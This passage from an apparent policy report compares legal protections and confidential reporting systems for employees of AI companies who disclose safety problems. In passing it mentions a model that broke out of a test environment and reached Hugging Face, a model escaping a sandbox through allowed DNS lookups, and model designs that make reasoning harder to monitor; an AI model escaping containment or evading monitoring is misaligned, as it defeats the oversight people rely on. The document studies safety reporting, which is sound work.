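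Someone in San Francisco can also use the form, but California law probably wouldn't protect her for doing so. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local rules, and SB 53's list of recipients includes no foreign authority. She would be safer giving the same information to California's Attorney General.

The Directive also protects people who go to the press or the public, but only under certain conditions. They are protected if they have already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. They can go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They can also do so if reporting to the authority would expose them to retaliation or is unlikely to work, for example because evidence might disappear.

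### Securities law and trade secrets in the United States

No federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. LawAI describes a patchwork of statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food, along with state court rulings that sometimes forbid dismissals that conflict with a clear public policy. AI company staff can use these protections when a safety problem also involves a violation of another law.

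Securities law offers the most useful protection. If a company tells investors that its model passed every safety test when it knows the model didn't, it may have misled them, and an employee can report this to the SEC. An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede such a report, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower awards.

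An employee who reports only to her company can lose a federal claim. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 finance law, protect only people who have reported to the SEC. Those rules offer double back pay. Someone who has used only her employer's hotline may still have a claim under section 1102.5, or under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if she works for a publicly traded company. To have Dodd-Frank's protection as well, she would need to write to the SEC before her employer retaliates.

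A useful report about a frontier model will often contain trade secrets, and an employee who discloses them can face a lawsuit or prosecution. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". This lets the employee show a lawyer her test results before she decides whether to report. The immunity does not cover disclosures to a journalist or to a non-profit expert who isn't a lawyer, and it may not cover copying thousands of files to find the secret.

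The federal immunity does not cover every report that SB 53 protects. SB 53 lets a covered employee tell the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken, and it forbids her company to fire her for doing so. But the immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so the company might still threaten her with a trade-secrets claim. She could answer that SB 53 forbids companies to prevent such reports. Her defense would be stronger if her report also named a law that she suspected the company of breaking.

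### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would give current and former employees and contractors of AI companies their own federal claim. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and two representatives introduced a companion bill in the House. It would protect reports of breaches of federal law on AI, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, and a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The case of the employee with the cyberattack test would fit this last category well.

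The bill would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for such a report, and it also covers the terms of "post-employment". The House version protects reports to recipients including regulators, the Attorney General, Congress, law enforcement and people inside the company, according to a summary by Congress Docket, an unofficial bill tracker. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

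An employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If it reached no final decision within 180 days, she could take her case to a jury in federal court. Congress Docket gives the deadline for suing as six years after the violation or three years after she discovers it, whichever is later, with a maximum of ten years. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration.

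AIWI wants the bill to cover equity explicitly, which could matter more to AI company staff than doubling back pay. Suppose an employee who earns $300,000 a year in salary and $700,000 in equity is dismissed and is out of work for a year. Double back pay would be $600,000 if a court counted only her salary and $2 million if it counted both. AIWI also points out that the bill does not penalise the company for the violation itself, and suggests a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue.

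The bill has broad support but has not become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which is responsible for the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

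The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires. Supporters would have to reintroduce it and start again in committee, possibly under new chairs, though they could reuse the text and would probably keep most of their allies. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. If the final defence bill includes the amendment, the protections could become law even if the separate bill expires.

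### Whether federal law could override the state protections

Congress could also weaken the protections that staff already have. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft had since been split into separate bills, which Obernolte hoped to recombine for a vote in December. According to Trahan's office, federal law would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

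It is unclear whether this would include SB 53's whistleblower chapter. That chapter is in the Labor Code, separate from the transparency rules, and a company can obey it without changing how it builds a model. But it applies only to frontier developers, so a court might treat it as part of the same state regulation. Section 1102.5 would very probably survive, because it applies to every employer in California.

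If the state transparency rules ceased to apply, the whistleblower chapter would protect fewer reports even if it survived, because there would be no violations of those rules to report. It would still protect reports of catastrophic dangers, and section 1102.5 would protect reports of violations of any federal rules that replaced the state's. The June draft also included its own whistleblower protections.

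Anthropic privately circulated another draft, which would stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who opposes it. This would shrink the list of reportable violations in the same way. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the language on state law.

In an executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and threatened to withhold some funding from states that have them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order cannot repeal SB 53, so the whistleblower chapter remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

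### Why anonymous reporters find retaliation hard to prove

To win a retaliation case in the United States, an employee generally has to show that she made a protected report, that her employer knew or suspected she had made it, that the employer then harmed her, and that the report contributed to the harm. If her anonymity partly fails, she may suffer retaliation that she can't prove. For example, if a vice president correctly guesses that she wrote the report, tells nobody, and passes her over for promotion six months later, she would have to prove that he suspected her.

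Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation because the employer "believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information", so an employee doesn't have to prove that the employer was certain she had made a report. The same words protect a colleague whom the employer wrongly suspects. SB 53's own chapter forbids retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" and does not mention belief. A wrongly suspected colleague might therefore have a claim if the report was about lawbreaking, but not if it was about a catastrophic danger that broke no law.

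Neither statute specifies how strong the belief has to be. A manager who thought there was a 29% chance that she wrote the report, as in the earlier example, might truthfully say he did not believe she did.

European law gives the employee more help. Under the Directive, once she shows that she made a report and suffered some harm at work, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had good reasons for its action. She doesn't have to prove that her manager knew about the report. An employer that didn't know who reported can still win, but it has to justify its action, and its documents may show whether anyone tried to identify her.

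An anonymous reporter can also identify herself later. If she suddenly gets a bad performance review, her lawyer can write to the company, say that she made the report, and attach the dated receipt. If the company acts against her after that, it can't claim it didn't know she had made the report. But she can't take the letter back, and it helps her little if the company had already decided to dismiss her. She should therefore discuss the timing with a lawyer when she makes the report, before there is any sign of trouble.

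### One disclosure to four recipients

Suppose the employee wants to disclose that her company published a false account of the cyberattack test. The table compares her legal position in San Francisco and in Munich. It assumes she has good grounds to believe that the company broke the relevant law, which is SB 53 in San Francisco and the EU's AI Act in Munich.

| Recipient | Does California law protect her? | Does EU law protect her? |
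|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | Yes, because the report reaches staff who can investigate | Yes |
| Regulator | Yes, if she goes to the Attorney General or another US government agency | Yes, if she goes to the AI Office or the responsible national authority |
| Non-profit | Generally no, though she can consult a lawyer who works there | Generally no, unless she meets the conditions for going public |
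| Journalist | No statute clearly does | Only if she meets the conditions for going public |

The law gives similar protection to reports made to the hotline and to the regulator, but the practical risks differ. A company that receives a hotline report knows someone has complained and can start searching for that person the same day. A regulator may not tell the company about a complaint for months. However, the company can stop a release much faster than a regulator can.

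If she goes to a non-profit, her protection depends on whom she speaks to and what she hands over. If she gives the test result to one of its lawyers to get advice about reporting a violation, trade-secret immunity applies, and privilege probably does too. Neither applies if she gives it to a safety expert in the same office. Such experts are not protected recipients under SB 53, and the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had dealt with them. She can still ask an expert a general question through AIWI's Third Opinion.

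Going to a journalist is the riskiest way to report in California. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. An employee fired for doing so might persuade a court that the dismissal violated public policy, but the result would be unpredictable.

In Munich, if she reports to the AI Office on 1 March 2027 and it takes no appropriate action, she could go to the press with legal protection from about the beginning of June, or from September if the case justifies the longer period that the Directive allows. If the company plans to release the model on 15 March, she can't wait that long and would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger. She wouldn't know whether a court agreed that the exception applied until after she had gone to the press.

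The order of an employee's disclosures also matters. If she talks to a journalist on Monday and calls the Attorney General on Tuesday, the law protects the call, but the company can argue that it fired her for talking to the journalist. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and a published article quoting a confidential document might be enough.

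## Confidential reporting in aviation, rail, medicine, nuclear power and finance

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and normally removes names before the aviation regulator sees the reports. This protects pilots without requiring them to sue an employer. Rail, medicine, nuclear power and finance have their own systems, some of which work on nearly the opposite principle. AI companies could borrow from all of them, but the aviation system is much better suited to reports of honest mistakes than to accusations against senior executives.

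### Why the aviation regulator gave the job to NASA

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misread the approach procedures for Dulles Airport, near Washington, and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and survived. They reported it through United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots. No system existed for warning the other airlines, according to *ASRS*, NASA's paper on the case for confidential reporting.

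The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew about the near miss too, because United had told it, according to *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study of whether nuclear power should copy the aviation model. The FAA had already tried to collect such reports itself. In the late 1960s it invited pilots to report near mid-air collisions and promised not to punish them, but few believed the promise. After the TWA crash it launched a second scheme, with limited immunity and anonymity, but pilots were still wary. They had good reason to hesitate before telling the FAA about a mistake, because it can suspend a pilot's licence.

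In August 1975 the FAA agreed to hand the work to NASA, which had no enforcement role and wanted the data for its research on human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Billings, one of its founders at NASA, counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter. NASA sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards and got 108 responses, 70 of which described action under way.

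This is good evidence that the choice of recipient matters, since the FAA had offered much the same protection a year earlier with little success. But pilots' representatives also helped design the new system and promoted it to their unions, which may have mattered as much as having NASA receive the reports.

### From the form to the returned slip

A reporter fills in a short form on paper or online, giving her name, address and telephone number in a section at the top called the identification strip. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They look for urgent hazards, group reports about the same event, and choose which ones to analyse in detail. They assign the others only a broad category.

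An analyst who doesn't understand something in a report can phone the reporter, which is the main reason the form asks for a name. Finlayson and Ims found that NASA often got the most out of a report only when an experienced analyst could talk to the person who wrote it.

Once the analyst has what he needs, NASA stamps the identification strip with the date and returns it to the reporter. It keeps no copy, according to the FAA circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The analyst also deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or the other people in the report. NASA then destroys the original and keeps the de-identified version in a database, much of which anyone can search.

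A report to NASA is therefore confidential at first and anonymous later. After NASA returns the strip, the reporter holds the only record connecting her to the report. She can still prove that she filed it, but NASA couldn't name her even if a court ordered it to. The drawbacks are that NASA can't call her again if a similar report arrives a year later, and that she has no proof of filing if she loses the strip.

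The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA is vouching for its own programme, but lawyers for pilots facing a suspension would be quick to point out a breach. NASA also bars its analysts from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline, and many of them are retired pilots, controllers and mechanics.

### The limited protection from penalties

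Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction on 1 June and descends below her assigned altitude. She reports it to NASA on 5 June. The FAA can't use her report, or anything it learns from the report, to punish her. But if an air traffic controller also noticed the descent, the FAA can open a case using the controller's evidence. It may then find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

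- She broke the rule by accident.
- The case doesn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

The returned strip is her proof, so pilots have a practical reason to report even if they don't expect NASA to fix anything. The waiver covers only FAA penalties, so her airline could still discipline her if it heard about the mistake some other way.

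Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. The form, as reproduced by NASA (2021), carries a warning in capital letters not to use it for either. The exception is reasonable, because nobody should be able to escape a criminal charge by reporting the crime to NASA. But reporters have to judge for themselves whether an event is an accident or a crime, and NASA makes its own decision only after it has their names.

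### How many reports NASA receives

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days. In 2023 it received 106,087, which brought the total to almost 2.1 million. In 2025 it was receiving about 11,000 a month, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025).

Fewer workers go directly to an outside body than these figures suggest, because airlines forward most of the aviation reports. In its *Supporting Statement*, a September 2025 filing to renew permission to collect the reports, NASA expected up to 126,000 aviation reports a year. Airlines would forward 107,100 of these from their own systems, and people would send the other 18,900, or 15%, directly.

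The forwarded reports come mostly from programmes that airlines run under agreements with the FAA and the pilots' unions. NASA's paper on confidential reporting warned that when a company keeps such reports to itself, fear of lawsuits can distort its investigation, reporters may hold back, and managers may hide information that makes the company look bad. Forwarding the reports to NASA lets other airlines learn from them, which solves the TWA problem, but it does little for a pilot who doesn't trust her employer.

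NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but by the end of 2023 it had sent 7,436 alerts to people who could fix the hazards reported. After one of them, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed stretch of pavement for an active one. It is hard to say how many accidents such changes have prevented. A 1982 review by the system's advisory committee found that 97.7% of a sample of 353 reports were relevant to safety, but a relevant report doesn't necessarily prevent anything. The number of reports doesn't measure safety either, because it also depends on how willing people are to send them.

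### CHIRP, rail close calls and patient safety organisations

NASA lists the UK's CHIRP, which began in 1982, among several foreign systems that follow its model. CHIRP is an independent charity that takes reports from aviation and shipping. It needs to know who the reporter is, because it can't check an anonymous account, but it keeps the name confidential. It differs from NASA's system mainly in that it will take up individual concerns. With the reporter's consent, it can send a de-identified version to the airline or the regulator and pass back the answer. It has no power to waive a penalty.

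American railway workers can report mistakes and near misses to the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which NASA also runs, if their railroad participates. Each participating railroad signs an agreement with the Federal Railroad Administration, the rail regulator, that protects reporters from employer discipline and government penalties. NASA removes the names and sends the reports to a team of worker, management and regulator representatives, who look for causes and suggest fixes.

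The rail system expects only about 4,000 reports a year. NASA puts the processing contract at roughly $3 million a year for each programme, or about $24 per aviation report and $750 per rail report. A small industry therefore has to pay far more per report, although $3 million is still very little compared with the cost of a train crash.

Medicine stands out for the legal secrecy of its reports. Under a 2005 US federal law, a hospital can send error reports to a patient safety organisation, which the US health department has listed as qualified to analyse them. A patient who sues the hospital generally can't obtain those reports or use them as evidence. The hospital often knows who made a report, because staff usually file it in the hospital's own system first. But the law forbids the hospital to punish someone for reporting in good faith, and a court can let a dismissed employee use the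 otherwise secret report to the extent needed to get their job back.

This privilege could help a hospital hide its mistakes. The law limits this risk by excluding ordinary records, so a patient can still get her medical chart, but not the discussion of what went wrong that the hospital prepared for the patient safety organisation.

### Nuclear allegations, audit committees and the securities regulator

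The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs a programme for allegations, its term for unverified claims of unsafe or improper conduct. A worker can phone the NRC or speak to one of the inspectors it stations at nuclear plants. The NRC may inspect the problem itself or ask the plant's owner to look into it, and it normally writes back to the worker with the result.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to keep a worker's name from her employer but doesn't promise to. If she alleges retaliation, for example, it usually has to name her, because the employer can't answer a charge about an unnamed employee. The NRC can fine the company, and it can also act when workers are afraid to complain. In 2016 it sent a public letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority after finding that operators at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns.

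An NRC inspector stationed at a plant has legal powers, and the plant's owner does not choose which workers may talk to him. AI companies have started to invite in evaluators, but OpenAI selects the employees that one of them, Apollo, may speak to.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to have an anonymous reporting channel. The audit committee, made up of independent directors who don't work for the chief executive, must set up a way for employees to report questionable accounting or auditing anonymously. Many companies hire a hotline vendor for this. The duty covers only accounting and auditing, so a listed AI company could satisfy it without letting anyone report a dangerous model to the committee.

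The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money collected in a case with penalties above $1 million. She can stay anonymous if she files through a lawyer, who checks her identity, keeps a form she has signed under penalty of perjury, and passes on the SEC's questions. The SEC must learn her name before it pays her, but by then the investigation is over. If her employer dismisses her in the meantime, she may have to give up her anonymity to sue.

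The table compares the seven systems. The identity column shows what normally happens to the reporter's name, leaving aside exceptions such as crimes and court orders.

| System | Who receives the report | Who knows the name | When identity is removed | What the reporter gains | Are individual cases investigated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (US aviation) | NASA, directly or from an airline | NASA at first; the airline too, if it forwarded the report | After analysis | Limited waiver of FAA penalties | No, though NASA may send an alert |
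| CHIRP (UK) | An independent charity | A few of its staff | Before anyone outside sees the report | A go-between, but no immunity | Sometimes taken up with the company or regulator |
| Rail close calls (US) | NASA | NASA at first | Before the railroad's review team sees the report | Protection from employer discipline and government penalties | The team looks for causes, not for someone to blame |
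| Patient safety organisations (US) | Usually the hospital, then the organisation | Usually the hospital | Before wider sharing | Legal secrecy and protection from retaliation | Yes, to find causes |
| NRC allegations (US nuclear) | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator keeps the name but tries to withhold it from the employer | Protection from retaliation | Yes |
| Audit-committee hotlines (US listed companies) | A vendor or company staff, under the committee's procedures | Nobody, if she reports anonymously | The company decides | Protection from retaliation | Yes |
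| SEC filing through a lawyer (US) | The SEC | The lawyer; the SEC before it pays an award | The lawyer withholds it from the start | A possible award and protection from retaliation | Yes, if the SEC takes up the tip |

### Learning from errors and pursuing wrongdoing

NASA's two systems and the patient safety organisations collect many reports of errors so that an industry can learn from them. They don't need to establish who was at fault, so they can discard names without losing the lesson. For example, if 50 pilots report misreading the same chart, the chart is probably bad.

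The NRC's allegation programme, the audit committees and the SEC pursue specific wrongdoing. They need to know who the reporter is accusing and have enough evidence to convince someone looking for reasons to doubt it. CHIRP falls in between, because it collects lessons for everyone but will also seek an answer for an individual reporter.

Many problems at an AI company would suit a reporting system meant for learning. An engineer might leave a test environment connected to the internet by mistake, and a colleague might notice before the model uses the connection. Someone might discover that a safeguard was switched off for two days after an update, or that a monitoring tool had silently stopped recording. The person who knows most about the problem is often the one who made the mistake, and she will be more willing to explain it if she doesn't expect to be fired. Other companies could have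 the same fault.

The break-out that reached Hugging Face would probably count as an accident in aviation terms, so a reporting channel that copied NASA's rules would exclude it. The useful report would have been an earlier one about a model that found a way out of a test environment and was stopped in time. If just one company had known about that earlier incident, it would have been in the same position as United in October 1974.

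The employee who saw a vice president remove the cyberattack test from a release file needs a system that pursues wrongdoing. NASA's analysts would delete her name, the vice president's, and possibly the company's, leaving only a general warning that test results can go missing before a release. That might be a useful lesson for other companies, but it would not stop this model from being released next week.

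Aviation workers need both kinds of system too. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, describe a separate law, AIR21, for aviation workers who suffer retaliation after reporting safety violations. They have 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. The department took nearly four years to investigate the complaint of John Barnett, who had raised concerns at Boeing. He died during his deposition, about three years later. Wilson and colleagues also point out that Boeing's whistleblowers didn't know about one another and so could not present their evidence together.

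*ASRS* says voluntary reporting systems usually have to exclude crimes and intentional unsafe acts from their protections, so it does not support setting up a learning system alone. An AI company that did so could claim to have copied aviation's safety practices while leaving its staff with nowhere to report misconduct.

### Would an aviation-style system work for AI companies?

Kris Shrishak, a technology policy researcher, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 for learning from AI near misses the way aviation learns from its own. The closest thing to a detailed test of the idea came after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when the NRC considered copying NASA's system and Finlayson and Ims spent about six months studying whether it could. They concluded that the system could work, but that several features of nuclear power made it harder. AI companies share most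 of those features.

The first is that there were only 75 operating nuclear plants, each run by the same people every day. A reader who could guess the plant might well guess the reporter. Aviation had thousands of commercial flights a day and several times as many private ones, so a report about a bad descent could have come from almost anywhere. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and as the earlier examples of anonymity sets showed, a test result may be known to only a few people at one of them.

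Finlayson and Ims suggested removing the names of the plant and its owner as well as the reporter's. That would help against outsiders but much less against the employer, which will recognise its own incident in any description detailed enough to be useful. The harm comes from the employer learning that somebody reported the incident.

The airlines' practice of forwarding reports is a better answer. If an AI company automatically sent the outside body every incident that its staff logged internally, an alert about one of those incidents wouldn't show that someone had contacted that body directly. Staff could also report directly, and their reports would be mixed in with the rest. This would protect only people who report incidents the company has already logged, so someone who reports an incident that her manager kept out of the log would still stand out.

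The body could also wait until a second company reported the same problem before warning the others. I don't think this is a good general rule, because it would have failed in 1974. United was the only airline known to have reported the Dulles problem, and the second crew to make the mistake died in the crash. For urgent hazards, the analysts would have to phone the reporter, explain how much the warning might reveal, and agree on the wording with her.

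#### Trade secrets and the people who read the reports

NASA can publish most of its database because aviation procedures, such as how to land at Dulles, aren't trade secrets. But a report about a frontier model might describe a training method that cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars to find. Wilson and colleagues reply that whistleblowers often don't need to reveal secrets to explain a danger. For example, the finding that a model is dangerous may not be secret even if the company's testing methods are. If the reporter does need to reveal a secret, they say, it can go to the authorities and not to competitors.

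This is persuasive for many near misses. The finding that "the test environment blocked web traffic but allowed domain name lookups" would help every company check its own systems without revealing how anyone trains a model. It is less persuasive for the concern that the researchers OpenAI dismissed had been discussing, that new model designs might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because the design that creates the danger is largely what a company would want to keep secret. An outside body could warn companies about such designs in general terms, but a competitor might learn from the warning that someone had made one work.

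The body would need analysts who understand the reports. NASA can hire retired pilots, but an AI body would have as much trouble as a shared review panel in finding experts with no stake in the companies. The body might also be tempted to have a language model read the reports first. When NASA asked for public comments on its systems in 2025, one person suggested using language models to understand the safety issues in reports, and another warned that automated processing would damage safety if it could not guarantee anonymity. The concern about anonymity is stronger for AI, because the reporter's employer might operate the model.

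The work would be impossible without automation at the airlines' volume, but AI companies would send far fewer reports. If 10,000 technical staff at five companies each sent one report every ten years, there would be 1,000 reports a year, or about four per working day, and a small team could read all of them. If the system cost $3 million a year, as NASA's does, each report would cost $3,000 and each company would pay $600,000 a year.

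#### Immunity without a regulator

Reporting a mistake can protect a pilot from having the FAA suspend her licence. AI engineers don't need a licence, and the laws on frontier models mostly penalise companies, so immunity would give them less reason to report. Finlayson and Ims saw the same problem in nuclear power, where the NRC usually punished the plant's owner and rarely the operator who had made the mistake. A promise of immunity would therefore have given operators little incentive to report.

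They proposed that the NRC waive some penalties for plants whose staff took part in the reporting system, which would give managers a reason to encourage reports. For AI, this would be a bad idea without strict limits, because a company could have its staff file hundreds of trivial reports and then claim a waiver for a serious violation. Waivers would also be hard to arrange, because California's Attorney General can't waive a penalty on behalf of New York or the European Commission, and none of them can stop a private lawsuit.

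But the penalty that AI company staff fear comes from their employer, who can waive it without a regulator, as the railroads have shown. An AI company could sign an agreement with the outside body promising not to dismiss an employee, reduce her pay or cancel her equity because she reported an honest mistake, including her own. It should also promise not to try to identify her. To be worth much, the agreement would have to let the employee enforce it in court, since otherwise only the company and the outside body might be able to. It could also state that staff may always contact the body without a manager's permission.

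Railroads sign confidential reporting agreements alongside a federal regulator that oversees them. An AI company that signed voluntarily could withdraw when a report became inconvenient. A law could prevent this by requiring frontier developers to take part, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting.

The federal agencies rely on exemptions from the freedom of information law to keep reporters' names from the public, but a private non-profit would have no comparable protection from a court order. Congress could also protect the non-profit's records by copying the privilege for patient safety organisations. As under that privilege, the company's own test logs would stay available to courts and regulators, so the company couldn't make a bad result secret by sending it to the outside body.

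#### Reports that accuse management

Finlayson and Ims considered the cheaper option of building on a reporting system that the nuclear industry was developing for itself. Reports in that system went through the plant's managers before reaching the industry's central office. They warned that each manager in the chain would play down awkward facts, and recommended using a neutral third party outside both the industry and the NRC. Finlayson and Newton later evaluated a version with anonymous reports and no penalties in *Nuclear Power Safety Reporting System* (1986), but the US nuclear industry doesn't appear to have adopted a national system of this kind. The NRC's allegation programme remains the main official route for a worker who thinks managers are at fault.

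A neutral third party would keep managers at AI companies from editing reports about mistakes, but it couldn't investigate the managers. It would need to send accusations elsewhere, such as to a committee of independent directors or the Attorney General. Copying NASA's rule for crimes would be dangerous here. If the third party forwarded every suspected fraud with the reporter's name attached, an employee who accused her vice president of hiding a cyberattack test could lose her anonymity because she had picked the wrong form.

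The form could prevent this by asking what kind of problem she wants to report before asking who she is. If she answers that someone hid or falsified a result, the site should tell her that the learning system can't investigate it, say who can, and suggest that she speak to a lawyer. If she sends the report anyway, an analyst should call her before passing it on, and forward her name only if she agrees or a court orders it.

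## What studies show about the use and results of anonymous and external channels

People who design reporting channels generally assume that staff will report more if they can do so anonymously or to someone outside the company. Researchers have mostly tested this by asking people what they would do in a hypothetical case. Evidence about real reports comes mainly from hotline vendors and fraud investigators, and hardly any of it concerns AI companies.

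### Whether people become more willing to report

In a typical experiment, participants read a short scenario about a colleague who falsifies the accounts and rate how likely they would be to report him. The researchers change one detail for some participants, such as who runs the hotline. Because the researchers assign the versions at random, a clear difference in average ratings is probably due to that detail.

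Steven Kaplan and Joseph Schultz (2007), in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, gave MBA students three cases of possible wrongdoing. Students offered an anonymous channel said they were less likely to use channels that would reveal their names. Some people who use an anonymous channel would therefore have reported openly without it, so a count of anonymous reports overstates how many extra reports the channel brings in.

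Experiments conflict on whether outside administration and stronger safeguards make people more willing to report. In *An Examination of the Effects of Procedural Safeguards on Intentions to Anonymously Report Fraud*, Kaplan, Kurt Pany and colleagues (2009) found that stronger safeguards did not make people more willing to use an anonymous channel, contrary to their expectations. In *Whistleblowing Intentions of Lower-Level Employees*, Jingyu Gao, Robert Greenberg and Bernard Wong-On-Wing (2015) varied who ran the channel, whether other people knew about the wrongdoing, and how powerful the wrongdoer was. They found that people were more willing to report through an externally run channel.

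*Under Which Conditions Are Whistleblowing "Best Practices" Best?* (Zhang, Pany and Reckers, 2013) offers a way to reconcile these results. Its participants also learned how the company had treated an earlier report, and the outside hotline helped most when that report had ended badly. People who trust their employer may gain little from an outside hotline, and a long list of safeguards may remind them that reporting is risky. If this is right, outside channels should help more at AI companies where staff have seen colleagues lose their jobs after safety disputes.

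But people risk nothing by saying they would report. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples with 18,781 people in total. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they actually did. The experiments can therefore suggest which of two channels people would prefer, but not how many more reports a company would get. Most of them also concern accounting fraud, where the participant knows that somebody has broken a rule, whereas the employee who saw the cyberattack test may not be sure that anyone has.

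### Whether anonymous reports are as useful

NAVEX, the vendor that runs Anthropic's hotline, publishes the largest set of figures on real reports. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another vendor, found almost the same share, 56%, among its clients' cases. The share varied widely across the organisations in NAVEX's data, from 12% or less at one in ten to 84% or more at another one in ten.

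In NAVEX's data, companies confirmed a median of 34% of anonymous reports, at least in part, and 50% of named ones. NAVEX sells hotlines and has an interest in making them look good, but the lower rate for anonymous reports doesn't help it do that.

The true gap may be wider, because NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, and anonymous reports probably end that way more often. In a hypothetical example, if investigators closed 25 of 100 anonymous reports and 5 of 100 named ones for this reason, they would confirm about 26 of the anonymous reports and 48 of the named ones. The gap would grow from 16 percentage points to 22.

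Part of the gap, though, is probably due to what people report rather than anonymity itself. People mostly give their names when they report data leaks or imminent threats, which are easy to check. They more often stay anonymous when they report rude or bullying behaviour, where it may be one person's word against another's. The table shows some of NAVEX's categories, using all reports pooled instead of medians.

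| Subject of the report | Anonymous | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Workplace civility | 43% | 48% |

Product quality and safety is probably the closest category to concerns about a dangerous AI model. It made up only 0.7% of all reports, and NAVEX's largest client industries are retail and health care, so the 69% may not apply to AI companies. A faulty appliance is also easier to test than a model that attacks only after some prompting.

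Anonymous reporters could make their reports more useful by logging back in to the reporting system, where investigators may have left questions. At the median organisation, only 31% did so, up from 26% the year before, so most of these questions probably went unread.

Anonymous reports can account for a large share of a company's confirmed cases, even though investigators confirm them less often than named ones. At a company that matched all of NAVEX's medians, 55 of every 100 reports would be anonymous, and investigators would confirm about 19 of those and about 22 of the 45 named reports. If that company stopped accepting anonymous reports, it could lose nearly half of its confirmed cases. It would lose fewer if some anonymous reporters gave their names instead, as Kaplan and Schultz's experiment suggests some would.

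The share of anonymous reports is much lower in *Occupational Fraud 2026*, published by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. The study covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55% of the tips came from employees. Only 14% of all tips were anonymous, so anonymous tips exposed about 6% of the frauds.

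The ACFE's figures and the vendors' figures can both be right because they count different things. The ACFE asked each investigator about the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024, and accepted only completed cases in which the investigator was reasonably sure who did it. Its tips include remarks to a supervisor, which are hardly ever anonymous, and tips from customers and suppliers. An anonymous tip that led nowhere would not appear at all. To judge how often anonymous tips succeed, one would also need to know how many anonymous tips people sent.

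### Whether heavier use goes with better outcomes

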